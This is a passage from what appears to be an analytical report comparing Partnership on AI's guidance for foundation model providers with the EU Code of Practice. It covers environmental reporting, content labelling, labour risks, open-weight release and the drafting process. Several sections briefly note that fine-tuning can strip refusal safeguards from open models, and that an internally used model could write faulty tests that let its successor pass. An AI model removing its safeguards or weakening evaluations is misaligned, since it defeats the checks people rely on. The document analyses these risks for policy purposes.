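| Gas burned on site | 640 | 0.16 |

The first row is useful for judging what Google buys, and the second for judging the load on local power stations. A provider that publishes only the first row makes its data centres look cleaner than the grids they run on. It would be better to publish the energy figure and both emission factors, as Elsworth and colleagues did, so readers can do the calculation themselves.

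Reported water use has the same problem. Google reported that cooling its data centres takes 0.26 millilitres (mL) of water per prompt, about five drops. Shaolei Ren, a University of California engineer whose research Google cites, objected that this leaves out indirect water use, such as the water power stations use for steam and cooling. "They're just hiding the critical information," he told The Verge, as quoted in PC Gamer's *They're just hiding the critical information*. *Google study directly measures electricity, water use and greenhouse emissions* cites an earlier study that counted indirect use and put GPT-3 at 10 to 50 mL per prompt, roughly 40 to 200 times Google's figure. Some of that difference probably comes from the older model and hardware.

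### Google's figure against Mistral's

Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) draws a wider boundary that includes server manufacturing, and it uses location-based emissions. It presents a life-cycle analysis of the model Mistral Large 2, which the consultancy Carbone 4 carried out with France's ecological transition agency. A 400-token reply, roughly a page of text, produced 1.14 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent and consumed 45 mL of water.

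That is about 38 times Google's figure for carbon and 170 times its figure for water. The carbon gap doesn't show that Mistral's model is 38 times as polluting, because part of it comes from how emissions from electricity are counted. With location-based accounting, Google's figure would be about 0.09 grams per prompt, which reduces the gap to a factor of 12. The rest could come from longer replies, a larger model, less efficient equipment or a fuller count of manufacturing, but the published figures aren't detailed enough to separate these. Mistral calls the study a first approximation, partly because nobody has a reliable inventory of what it takes to make the chips.

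Elsworth and colleagues also left out training, which Mistral included. Mistral reports 20,400 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent and 281,000 cubic metres of water. It calls these totals the footprint of training but also says the model had generated them after 18 months of use, so it is unclear how much came from each. If training accounts for all of it, each reply's share depends on how many replies the model ever gives. Training would add about 2 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per reply over 10 billion replies, which is more than generating the reply emits, and 0.2 grams over 100 billion.

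Google's choice of a median also makes total energy use hard to estimate. Suppose nine prompts use 0.2 Wh each and a tenth, a long research task, uses 20 Wh. The median is 0.2 Wh but the mean is 2.18 Wh, so multiplying the median by the number of prompts would miss about 90% of the energy. Elsworth and colleagues chose the median because a few heavy prompts distort the mean. That is reasonable for describing a typical prompt, but a total has to include the heavy ones. Their paper also doesn't give the number of prompts. The energy per median prompt fell 33-fold in a year, but total energy would still have risen if use had grown by more than that.

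Customers who want to choose an efficient model have even less information. No AI company has published how much energy one of its models uses compared with another, according to Heatmap's *Which AI Models Use the Most Energy?* (2026). The Sustainable AI Group therefore measured open models on known hardware, matched each closed model to the open ones that performed most like it, and estimated its energy use from theirs. The group estimates that Anthropic's and OpenAI's big models (Opus and Sol) use almost four times as much energy, on average, as their small ones (Haiku and Terra). Its chief executive said he hoped that companies that disagree would publish their own data. Outside estimates like this can put pressure on providers, but providers could settle the question by publishing meter readings they already have.

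### Labelling synthetic content

Guideline 21 covers realistic images, audio and video that an average person could not recognise as synthetic. The provider should offer both direct disclosure that the audience can see or hear, such as a caption, and indirect disclosure embedded in the file, such as a watermark or metadata recording which tool made it. The provider should also evaluate how well each method works and explain its choice.

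Using both captions and metadata makes sense because they fail in different ways. Someone can crop out a caption, and taking a screenshot usually removes the metadata. A watermark within the image may survive cropping and screenshots, but only someone with the right detector can read it. However, metadata that names the creator could put an activist in danger, which is one reason the baseline includes privacy in the evaluation.

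These methods work best when people do not intend to deceive. The OECD says that tracing the origin of content is extremely difficult at the scale and speed of the internet, and that people can easily manipulate metadata. A fraudster can also use a model that adds no watermark. A missing label is therefore weak evidence that a video is real, and viewers who rely on labels might trust unlabelled fakes more. Partnership on AI covers synthetic text only in its recommended practices, perhaps because a short passage has little room for a hidden mark and anyone can retype it.

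### When a labour market risk is severe enough to disclose

Under guideline 22, the provider should consult experts and affected communities before setting a clear threshold for when labour market risks are severe enough to disclose. Partnership on AI doesn't suggest a number or unit for this threshold. The provider should then assess the likely risks, share its findings and methods, and review the threshold regularly.

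A hypothetical example shows how much depends on this. An occupation has 500,000 full-time workers. A model can do 40% of their work, and half of employers adopt it. If the adopting employers have half of the workers, the amount of work affected is:

500,000 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 100,000 full-time jobs' worth

This is not a forecast of 100,000 redundancies. Employers might cut jobs, but they might also shorten hours, or give the workers other things to do. Whether the provider has to disclose the risk depends on the measure and the threshold:

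| Measure | Result | Threshold that leads to disclosure | Threshold that does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time jobs' worth of work | 100,000 | 50,000 | 150,000 |
| Share of the occupation's work | 20% | 10% | 25% |
| Share of work in a country with 30 million workers | 0.33% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Jobs lost, if employers cut one for every five affected | 20,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |

None of these thresholds is unreasonable, so a provider that prefers to say nothing can probably justify doing so. The inputs are also uncertain. For example, if only a quarter of employers adopt the model, the first result falls to 50,000.

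Separate thresholds for each company can also miss the combined effect of similar models. Suppose three providers share this market equally and each has a disclosure threshold of 50,000 jobs. Each counts about 33,000 jobs' worth of work as its own effect, so none discloses anything, although together they affect 100,000. A threshold for the whole occupation, whichever model employers use, would avoid this.

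A provider that counts only redundancies can also miss harm to people who keep their jobs. Partnership on AI reports that call centre productivity has risen by 14% to 15% with AI assistance, but that wages have not kept pace and management by algorithm has added to the pressure on workers. The simplest improvement would be for providers to publish the assessment whatever the result. Readers could then apply their own thresholds, so the provider's choice of threshold would matter much less.

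### How much of this the EU Code covers

The EU Code mainly concerns documentation, copyright and severe risks from the most advanced models, so it covers effects on society unevenly. The AI Act itself fills some of the gaps.

| Subject | EU Code | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Independent evaluators for the most advanced models, with exceptions | Public summary of training content |
| Data workers | No commitment on pay or conditions | No duty on model providers |
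| Human rights | Fundamental rights considered when identifying systemic risks | Similar, for the most advanced models |
| Feedback | Contact point for copyright complaints | Downstream developers can complain to the AI Office |
| Environment | Record of the energy used in training, for regulators on request | Known or estimated energy use in technical documentation |
| Synthetic content | No labelling commitment | Machine-readable marking of synthetic content |
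| Labour market | No threshold or disclosure | No duty on model providers |

Signatories of the Code must record a specific quantity for energy, which is firmer than anything in guideline 20, but the figure isn't automatically made public. A provider that followed both documents would already have the figure and could publish it. A signatory could keep every commitment in the Code without considering data work or the labour market.

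### Should providers answer for effects they don't control?

Providers can object that many of these effects result from other people's decisions. A provider doesn't hire or dismiss the 500,000 workers in the example, and may not know which employers use its model. An employer that cuts jobs has chosen to do so, and might have done the same with a rival's model. Holding the provider responsible could also mean holding the employer less responsible than it should be.

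The OECD accepts part of this argument. A company contributes to a harm only if its part is substantial, and one company's responsibility should not pass to another. In one scenario, a university obtains the worker-monitoring tool for a study and secretly uses it on its own staff. The developer has not contributed to that harm, because it had no good reason to expect it.

The objection is much weaker for effects that providers control. They choose their data vendors, know how much electricity their computers use, and decide whether to add a watermark. The objection applies mainly to effects on human rights and the labour market, where customers make many of the decisions.

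Even there, providers have information that nobody else has. A provider that runs its own model can see in its usage data much of what people across the economy are handing over to it. An employer knows about its own job cuts and a statistics office can see employment falling, but neither can see which tasks are being handed over across the economy. Providers also influence many companies at once. The OECD lists foundation models among possible "control points", places in a value chain where a few companies deal with many others, so checking those few saves effort elsewhere.

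Having the data is a good reason for a provider to disclose it, but not to make the provider compensate everyone who loses a job. It seems fair to hold providers responsible for the outcomes of their own decisions, such as how much data workers are paid, and for measuring and warning about the effects of decisions their customers make. In the labour example, the provider could publish its evidence for the 40% estimate and its usage figures by type of task, while employers report how many jobs they cut. Some workers already have a say in employers' decisions. Partnership on AI reports that a writers' guild has negotiated protections against AI through collective bargaining, and that an oversight committee in Europe's banking sector reviews AI-driven job cuts before they take effect. A provider's figures could help such a committee, which would otherwise have to rely on the bank's own account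 of what the model can do.

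## How do the demands change with a model's capability and openness?

Most of the guidelines described so far come from the list for a frontier model that the provider offers only through its own interface. Providers of other models get shorter lists. In its online tool, Partnership on AI asks what the model can do and how the provider plans to release it, then shows the guidelines that apply.

### Sorting a model

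The provider first chooses one of three model types:

- **Specialised** models do a narrow task, have few general abilities and are less open to misuse. A music generator is one example.
- **Advanced** models work across many tasks, produce convincing text, images, audio or video, or could help with impersonation or attacks. Chatbots and image generators belong here, as do narrow models for high-risk fields such as biology.
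- **Frontier** models significantly advance on the state of the art. The signs are much greater capabilities than current models have, far more parameters or computing power than usual, a greater ability to learn by themselves, and a released interface through which the model can act in the real world. One sign is enough.

If a model could fit two types, the provider should choose the more capable one.

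The provider then chooses a release type. In an open release, it publishes at least the weights. In a restricted release, people use the model only through an interface or service the provider controls. In closed development, only staff and a few outside testers can use the model. A research release is a limited release that demonstrates an idea, such as a demo or a modified version of an existing model, and would need much more work before anyone could sell it. There is no rule for borderline cases, so a provider that publishes weights "for research" could arguably pick the release type with the lighter demands.

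The last question is whether the release is a major update to an existing model. An update counts as major if it drastically improves the model, creates new risks that need testing, or meaningfully widens the model's possible uses. Connecting a model to live databases is one example. After a major update, the provider should go through the guidelines again "as appropriate". This check could miss gradual change. A provider could make 12 small improvements in a year, none of them drastic, and end up with a far more capable model.

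### How the list grows and shrinks

The number of guidelines for each combination is:

| | Open | Restricted | Closed | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised | 10 | 11 | 5 | 8 |
| Advanced | 19 | 19 | 5 | 10 |
| Frontier | No list | 22 | 8 | 13 |

A company that offers a music generator through its own website has 11 guidelines to follow. If it offers a chatbot instead, it has eight more, covering outside evaluation, red teaming, incident reporting, decommissioning, transparency standards, human rights, environmental impacts and synthetic content. A frontier model adds another three, on responsible iteration, the pre-systems card and labour market risks, for a total of 22.

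Advanced models have 19 guidelines under both open and restricted release, but the content of some guidelines differs between the two. A provider that controls access should check users' identities and limit how fast they send requests. One that publishes the weights can do neither, so it should instead publish a licence that forbids harmful uses and build in safety features that are hard to remove. It monitors the model by reading public feedback on forums and on sites such as GitHub. Only the baseline for open release includes testing whether someone could undo the safeguards by training the model further.

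More capable models don't always face stricter demands. Openness to third-party inspection is a baseline practice for a specialised model under restricted release, but only a recommended one for an advanced model. Partnership on AI gives no reason for this difference, which may be an oversight.

### Why frontier models with open weights have no list

Partnership on AI says the guidelines are more extensive for more capable models and for more widely available ones. The table only partly supports the claim about availability. Closed development has the fewest guidelines, but open release never has more than restricted release, and all 22 guidelines apply to frontier models under restricted release.

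The guidance advises a provider that selects "frontier" and "open" to "err towards staged rollouts and restricted access" at first, because the model may have abilities that nobody has tested enough in use. Open release may become viable later, once norms have matured and the provider has shown that its safeguards are adequate.

The missing list is the strictest answer in the tool, since it amounts to advice not to release the model's weights yet. That makes sense because a provider can no longer fix or withdraw a model for everyone once the weights are public.

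However, a provider that publishes anyway gets no help, and one that waits doesn't know what evidence would be enough to justify publishing. After public comments asked for more on open models, Partnership on AI published a follow-up in July 2024. *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, by Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang, acknowledged that nobody had yet set out risk thresholds that would weigh against open release. Until someone does, a provider determined to publish a frontier model could at least follow every guideline on the restricted list that it can carry out before release, and add the measures for open models.

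### Dividing the work along the value chain

Srikumar and colleagues drew on a workshop that Partnership on AI held with GitHub in April 2024. They first note that other organisations gain some of the control that the provider gives up. Hosting services such as Hugging Face let people download or run the model. Adapters fine-tune it, which means training it further for a particular purpose. Application developers build products with it, and social networks and app stores distribute the results.

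They list 15 measures in three groups:

- **Prevent (10):** filter the training data, test for safety and misuse, label AI-generated content, guide downstream developers, publish a licence, moderate hosted models, add safeguards for particular uses, release in stages, build durable safeguards into the model, and give it a digital "fingerprint" so that others can trace it.
- **Detect (2):** monitor misuse and feedback, and set up channels for reporting incidents.
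- **Respond (3):** penalise people who break the rules, plan how to withdraw a model and handle incidents, and publish transparency reports.

Each measure has one or more primary actors. The table counts how many measures each kind of organisation leads or helps to lead.

| Group | Model providers | Adapters | Hosting services | Application developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent (10) | 8 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
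| Detect (2) | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Respond (3) | 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 |

Providers do most of the prevention, because they alone choose the training data and decide when to publish. Hosting services take part in every response, since they can still take down a model or suspend an account. Adapters lead on only one measure, even though fine-tuning is the main way to remove a model's safeguards. Srikumar and colleagues suggest that policymakers may need to pay closer attention to adapters as their part of the industry matures.

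When several organisations share a task, each can also more easily leave it to the others. For example, three kinds of organisation share primary responsibility for incident reporting channels. If a user reports a dangerous version of a model to the service that hosts it, the original provider may never hear about it unless the two have agreed to pass reports on.

Partnership on AI later organised its downloadable checklist for advanced open models into "prevent", "detect" and "respond". Its online tool still lists 19 guidelines for the same models, arranged by stage. The two overlap, but none of the checklist's 15 measures covers data workers' pay, energy use or human rights assessments, so a provider that used only the checklist would miss much of the societal guidance.

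### Following intimate images through the chain

Srikumar and colleagues illustrate the value chain with sexual images of real people made without their consent. Suppose a man wants to make such an image of a colleague, using an image model that anyone can download. Several organisations could get in his way:

1. The model provider can screen sexual material out of the training data and add filters.
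2. An adapter can keep those filters when it fine-tunes the model. A malicious adapter might instead make a version designed for these images.
3. A hosting service can ban such versions and remove them.
4. The developer of an image app can detect attempts to make these images and let people report them.
5. A social network can remove the image and limit its spread.

None of these steps is reliable alone, and the man may avoid some of them. He could bypass app developers by running the model on his own computer, and social networks by sending the image through an encrypted messaging service.

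The hosting service's step may matter most. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, point out that once someone shares a fine-tuned version, people without technical skills can easily use it. They think stopping the general models from spreading is generally not feasible, because many can run on a phone or laptop, but that cracking down on versions tailored to this abuse is both feasible and justified. Removing those versions from popular sites would stop many people who could not make their own, though not experts.

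In May 2026, EU lawmakers agreed on changes to the AI Act that included prohibitions concerning non-consensual intimate content (*EU AI Act Gets First Major Update*). The amending law came into force on 27 July and added two banned practices (*Digital Omnibus on AI*).

### The limits of licences, watermarks and built-in safeguards

A licence mainly affects people who intend to obey it, because usually only the rights holder or its agent can enforce the terms, and the provider may not know who has a copy of the model. Licences that forbid certain uses also conflict with open-source norms. Srikumar and colleagues warn that such licences may push users towards less restricted models, which could reduce investment in the safest ones.

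If separate software adds a watermark after the model produces its output, anyone running the model can leave that software out. In 2024, Srikumar and colleagues wrote that embedding watermarks in a language model's weights was not technically feasible, and that no robust method existed for watermarking text from either open or closed models. They saw more promise for images, audio and video.

Safeguards inside the model, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests, are harder to leave out, but further training can reverse them. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that researchers have found it surprisingly easy to retrain a safe open model to comply with harmful requests. Some researchers are trying to design models that stop working when someone tampers with them. But *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026)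 says it is still unclear how effective safeguards for open models will be, and that companies have little incentive to develop robust ones.

This is a problem for the PAI baseline, under which providers of advanced open models should build in safety features that people cannot easily remove. There may not yet be a reliable way to do that, so a provider would be wiser to assume that the safeguards will fail. Srikumar and colleagues suggest testing for this by fine-tuning the model to behave as badly as possible and measuring what it can do. If the fine-tuned model is too dangerous to publish, the provider should not rely on refusals to make the release safe.

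### How much risk do open weights add?

People who disagree about open models often agree that someone could misuse them. They disagree about marginal risk, meaning how much risk a release adds to what already exists. Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for assessing it:

1. Identify the threat and who might carry it out.
2. Estimate the risk without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
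4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

They checked seven earlier studies of misuse, and six had left part of this out. They then made preliminary assessments of two threats. For intimate images, they judged that open models added considerable risk and that defence was hard. For automated searches for software flaws, they judged the added risk low. In February 2024 they knew of no evidence that attackers had succeeded with open models, and defenders could use the same tools.

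The finding about software flaws now looks out of date. Kapoor and colleagues had assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders, and had expected the risk to evolve. *Media Monitor* reports that in September 2026 Anthropic argued that GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, posed a major cyberattack risk. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the hacking abilities of leading open models were only four to seven months behind those of the best closed ones.

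Open models also have large benefits. A hospital can run one without sending patients' records to another company. Researchers can study the weights, and a small firm can adapt a model to a language that large companies neglect. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute told MIT Technology Review that the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power. Closed models can be misused as well, so a fair comparison weighs an open model's risks against those of a closed model whose safeguards sometimes fail.

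Both sides have commercial interests. Anthropic sells access to closed models, while Nvidia sells the chips that run open ones, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants the US to develop more of them. These interests are a reason to check each side's evidence, but they don't show which side is right.

How much risk a new model adds depends largely on what it is compared with. Before OpenAI released its open model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tested the model on practical biology knowledge that could help with weapons. The model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and other leading open models did about as well (*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*). Gpt-oss-120b therefore probably added little risk beyond those open models, but it could add much more when compared with a closed model whose provider blocks dangerous requests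 and bans accounts.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that small increases in risk can also accumulate. If ten successive releases each raise the risk by 5% over the previous level, every provider can truthfully say it added little, yet the total risk rises by 63% (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63). Providers could avoid this by also comparing each release with a fixed starting point.

The case for withholding an open model seems strongest where an ability is new and defenders can use the delay. If software companies can use a closed model to find and fix most serious flaws within six months, an open model with the same ability does less damage if it is released after seven. Hospitals that take two years to update their systems would still be exposed. Withholding one more model would do less to prevent AI-generated intimate images, because people already have capable models on their computers.

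### Models that companies use only internally

Partnership on AI sets eight guidelines for frontier models in closed development, which it describes as work inside an organisation "before any potential public availability". None of them covers evaluation by outside researchers, public reporting, monitoring or incident reporting. A short list is reasonable for a brief period of testing, when few people can use the model.

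It is much less suitable when a company uses an unreleased model internally. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) reports that developers increasingly use such models for AI research and engineering. It classes this work as "privileged tasks", along with generating training data, evaluating models and maintaining the company's infrastructure. If an unreleased model writes a faulty test for its successor, the successor might pass when it should have failed, and the company could then release it to millions of people.

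*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes internal use as "upstream" of release. A company's choices about internal models affect which products exist later and how soon, but outsiders can't see those choices. They can complain about a public model, and companies often respond by making improvements. The boundary between research and deployment is also unclear, so a company could avoid some legal duties by describing a model as research, even if its engineers use it every day.

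*Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, a forum post by danielms (2026), argues that internal models are the greater danger because they are far ahead of open ones and could begin to improve themselves. The author works for a company that serves open models, and so has an interest in this conclusion. The argument is still somewhat persuasive, because someone who downloads a model's weights rarely has the computing power to train a better one. But the argument applies mainly to runaway AI research and does little to reduce concerns about hacking or intimate images.

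The closed development list also has errors. In the online tool, the text under the heading on security vulnerabilities describes the pre-systems card, so the tool gives providers no security practices, even though theft is one of the main risks for an unreleased model. The Partnership on AI downloadable checklist has the right security text but leaves out the pre-systems card. Both versions include external red teaming in their baseline practices, but the checklist also makes commissioning independent experts to do it a baseline practice, while the tool lists this only as recommended. A careful provider should read both and follow the stricter version.

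Monitoring would be the easiest addition, because the company runs the model itself and can log everything it does. Disclosure is harder. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* found no standard procedure for reporting on internal models, although regulators in California, New York and the EU require some reports that could cover them. The EU's AI Office included the automation of AI research in a review of recent developments that it presented to an advisory group in November 2026, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

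### The EU's computing threshold

EU law sorts general-purpose models mainly by how much computation their training used. A model poses "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, and regulators presume that it does if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The European Commission can also designate a model that used less. The Safety and Security chapter of the EU Code applies only to models with systemic risk.

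A common rule of thumb for estimating the computing used in training is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would use about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold. With 17 trillion tokens it would use 1.02 × 10^25 and be over it, although the two models might be almost equally capable.

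A number is useful because a provider can calculate it before training and a regulator can check it afterwards. This matters more now that the Commission can evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million. It has had these powers since August 2026, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

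However, the threshold dates from 2023. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April 2026 that tens of models would probably pass it within months and that the Commission had not committed to changing it. France and Germany had pushed for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported revising the threshold and letting providers rebut the presumption of systemic risk.

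Raising the compute threshold would solve only part of the problem, because better training methods let companies build equally capable models with less computing. If training became twice as efficient each year, a model that needed 10^25 operations in 2023 would need about 1.25 × 10^24 in 2026. The threshold may therefore be too low to single out today's leading models and still miss some models as capable as the leaders of 2023.

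### A fixed number or a moving frontier?

Partnership on AI mostly avoids this by defining a frontier model relative to the current state of the art, so the definition moves as models improve. But a model can then stop being "frontier" without becoming safer. Suppose the company's model can write working cyberattacks when it comes out in January, and a rival releases a better model in June. The company could then argue that its model is only "advanced" and publish the weights under the list of 19 guidelines. The attacks would work as well as before, unless defenders had fixed the flaws they exploit in those five months.

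The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) also uses a relative measure, comparing open models with the best closed ones. An open model that is more capable would get the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring. One at the same level would get standard evaluations, and one well below would get lighter checks. This directs the most effort to releases that add new abilities. But if closed models improve quickly, a model "well below the frontier" in 2028 could be more dangerous than the best models of 2026.

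A fixed computing threshold seems most useful for deciding which models need testing. The provider's other obligations would then depend on the test results. A model that can write working attacks would face the same demands regardless of what its rivals can do, until there was evidence that defences had improved. Regulators would still need a way to cover smaller models that turn out to be dangerous, as the Commission can through its power to designate models.

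The 2023 categories have become dated, as AI agents show. Few models could act in the real world in 2023, so that ability was a reasonable sign of a frontier model. Partnership on AI kept the criterion in the 2024 checklist, which refers to "agentic AI". By then it already covered ordinary products, since in October 2024 Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer. The tool still gives Claude as an example of an advanced model, along with Bard, a name Google dropped in early 2024.

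Meta's Muse Glimmer is an even more awkward case. It is an open agentic model that Hedlin links to as an example of one small enough to run on a personal device. If Meta supplies an interface through which Muse Glimmer can act, that alone makes it a frontier model under the guidance, and Meta should at first have held back the weights. Yet it could easily fall below the compute threshold in EU law. A model with 10 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, for instance, would use about 9 × 10^23 operations, less than a tenth of the threshold.

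Neither result is much of a guide to how dangerous the agent is. The danger depends more on which accounts it can use, whether anyone can undo its actions and how quickly someone can stop it. The tool classes both an agent that drafts emails for approval and one that can empty a bank account as frontier models, and the EU calculation doesn't account for the difference either. Partnership on AI said it would keep its model and release categories current, but the latest update on the tool's page dates from July 2024.

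## Who drafts the guidance, and how do they reach agreement?

Most of the wording in the PAI Guidance comes from about six months of meetings in 2023. Many participants worked for companies that the guidance addresses, so it matters who took part and how they settled their differences.

Companies had already written such advice by themselves. In June 2022, Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs published a short joint list of practices for deploying their language models, which advised providers to prohibit misuse, reduce unintended harm and work with outsiders. The PAI Guidance repeats several details from the list, including terms of use, published accounts of a model's weaknesses and decent treatment of data workers. Partnership on AI went further by bringing people from outside the industry into the drafting.

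### How Partnership on AI wrote its guidance

In December 2022, Partnership on AI formed a Safety Critical AI Steering Committee to guide the work. According to Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Safety and Responsibility*, the committee's members came from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Anthropic, Google DeepMind, IBM, Meta and the philanthropic investor Omidyar Network, as well as research institutes in Canada, the US and the UK. The committee held its first meetings before the end of that year.

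Drafting formally began in April 2023 with a workshop Partnership on AI held with IBM. A working group developed the text over the summer, and in July the board consulted experts in fields such as civil rights, media and labour. More than 40 institutions took part in some way, according to Partnership on AI's *Developing General Purpose AI Guidelines*. Partnership on AI (2023) released the draft for public comment in London on 24 October, eight days before the UK government opened its AI Safety Summit.

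Partnership on AI promised an October release while the working group was still meeting. Such a deadline is useful because a group like this could otherwise argue for years. It probably also made it tempting to leave the hardest questions open.

### The 15 members of the working group

Partnership on AI names 15 members:

| Companies (8) | Research and civil society bodies (5) | Partnership on AI staff (2) |
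|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Ada Lovelace Institute | Kasia Chmielinski |
| Apple | Alan Turing Institute | Madhulika Srikumar, who led the project |
| Google | Berkeley Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity | |
| Google DeepMind | Center for Governance of AI | |
| IBM | The Future Society | |
| Meta | | |
| Microsoft | | |
| OpenAI | | |

Companies therefore had eight of the 15 members, or eight of 13 (62%) excluding staff. Google and Google DeepMind have the same parent, so the eight came from seven corporate groups, all of which train their own models. Nobody came from a firm that only builds on other people's models, such as the maker of a CV screener, or from a hosting service such as Hugging Face. No member came from a trade union or from an organisation based in Asia, Africa or Latin America.

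Having a majority of the members doesn't guarantee the companies control. Partnership on AI mentions no voting rule, and the companies don't always want the same thing. Meta was publishing its models' weights in 2023, while OpenAI and Anthropic kept theirs private, so a strict guideline on open release would have divided them. But they shared an interest on other questions, such as whether to set a minimum time for outside testing. On those questions, the five researchers would have faced eight people with a reason to prefer flexible wording.

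Some members had more than one role. Jerremy Holland of Apple also chaired Partnership on AI's board. Anthony Barrett of the Berkeley centre is the lead author of the Berkeley profile, so when that profile and the PAI Guidance recommend the same practice, the two recommendations aren't independent.

The guidance's web page also includes praise from ten supporters. All ten served on the board, the steering committee or the working group, so their praise is evidence that participants were satisfied but little evidence of what outsiders thought. One of them, Esha Bhandari of the ACLU, supported the guidance but also called for updated regulation.

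The working group accounts for only 13 of the more than 40 institutions. Some of the others may have had a large influence through workshops, or almost none, and a list of names doesn't show which.

### What "consensus" can mean

Partnership on AI presents the guidance as based on consensus, but it also warns readers not to take the text as representing the views of the contributors or their organisations. Both statements can be true only if "consensus" means something weaker than every contributor endorsing every line.

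Formal standards bodies such as ISO use "consensus" in a weaker sense, requiring that no important party keeps up its opposition on a substantial issue, but not that everyone agrees. Partnership on AI can probably claim something similar at most. A member might have disliked the guideline on environmental impacts but said nothing because it decided that objecting wasn't worth the effort.

The list of members therefore doesn't show which companies have committed to the guidance. Two people from Google's corporate group helped with it, but Google could still say it never signed guideline 17, which calls for paying data workers above the local living wage.

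The disclaimer may have made the text bolder, though. Because the text bound nobody, an employee could support a practice she thought was right without guaranteeing that her company would follow it. If she had needed her legal department's approval for each sentence, she would have had to oppose any such practice.

### How disagreement affects the wording

Suppose the 13 outside members discuss how many weeks external evaluators should get before a release. The numbers are invented. The eight company employees would accept at most 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4 and 6 weeks, and each of the five researchers would accept up to 8 weeks.

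A majority vote would let the group ask for four weeks, which eight of the 13 would accept. If everyone has to agree, the group can ask for only one week, because one company won't accept more. This is the "lowest common denominator" problem. When agreement must be unanimous, adding members can't increase the number of weeks, and reduces it if a new member will accept only less than a week, so a broader process can produce weaker guidance.

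The researchers have limits too. Suppose they would rather leave than put their names to anything under three weeks. Now no number suits everyone, since the researchers insist on at least three and one company will go no higher than one. If the group wants to keep all its members, it has to write something other than a single number. The PAI Guidance contains examples of several solutions:

| Solution | Example |
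|---|---|
| Leave out the number | Providers set their own threshold for disclosing labour market risks |
| Write two tiers | A feedback channel for direct users is a baseline practice, but seeking the views of other affected people is only recommended |
| Add a qualifier | Providers of specialised open models should publish a licence against harmful uses "as appropriate" for the model's domain and task |
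| Postpone the question | Notes explain that baseline practices for the pre-systems card and incident reporting are still emerging |

In the example, the group could make one week the baseline and recommend four, or it could ask for "sufficient" time, as the PAI Guidance does. Everyone agrees that evaluators need time, so all the members can accept "sufficient" even if they disagree about how much time that is.

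Some guidelines are softened a great deal. For specialised open models, the guideline on monitoring has no baseline. Partnership on AI only recommends that providers "consider lightweight ongoing monitoring", so a provider could consider monitoring, decide against it and still have followed the recommendation.

But vague wording can have causes other than disagreement among drafters. A music generator needs less monitoring than a chatbot, so "as appropriate" can be a sensible way to cover both. Drafters may also leave out a number because nobody knows what it should be. In 2023, Partnership on AI correctly described third-party auditing as an open challenge.

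One way to distinguish disagreement from ignorance is to check whether other drafters were more specific. The EU Code gave 20 business days as an example for outside evaluation less than two years after the PAI Guidance appeared, so PAI's members could probably have given a figure in 2023 if they had wanted to, although they had less experience to base it on. The EU Code has no threshold for labour market risks either, which makes ignorance a more plausible explanation for that gap. Partnership on AI could remove much of the guesswork by publishing a short list of the points members disagreed on, without naming anyone.

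### How the EU drafted its Code

The European Commission asked independent experts to write the EU Code. Its AI Office appointed them as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups, as the European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024) explains. There were 13 of them. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2025), the groups covered:

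- transparency and copyright
- identifying and assessing systemic risks
- technical measures to reduce those risks
- governance measures to reduce them

Nearly 1,000 people attended the online opening meeting on 30 September 2024. They included model providers, companies that build on models, academics and campaign groups, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). Providers also had separate workshops from 23 October. In the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs mention further meetings with EU governments and the European Parliament. They invited participants and observers to submit written comments on that draft by 30 March 2025. The final version appeared on 10 July.

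Partnership on AI has described this approach as similar to its own, and both processes invited companies, academics and civil society. But company employees sat in the group that developed the PAI Guidance, while in the EU they argued their case to experts who then decided the wording. A company could tell the chairs that 20 business days was too long, but it couldn't block the figure by refusing to agree.

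If the thousand people divided evenly among the four groups, however, each group would have 250 members, and a two-hour meeting would give each member less than 30 seconds to speak. The AI Office therefore had to limit how much attention each person received, and its method drew the most detailed criticism of the process.

### The charge of privileged access

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, and the German organisation LobbyControl jointly investigated the drafting of the Code by interviewing insiders and reading lobbying papers. In *Coded for Privileged Access* (April 2025), Corporate Europe Observatory accuses large technology companies of using their better access to weaken the Code.

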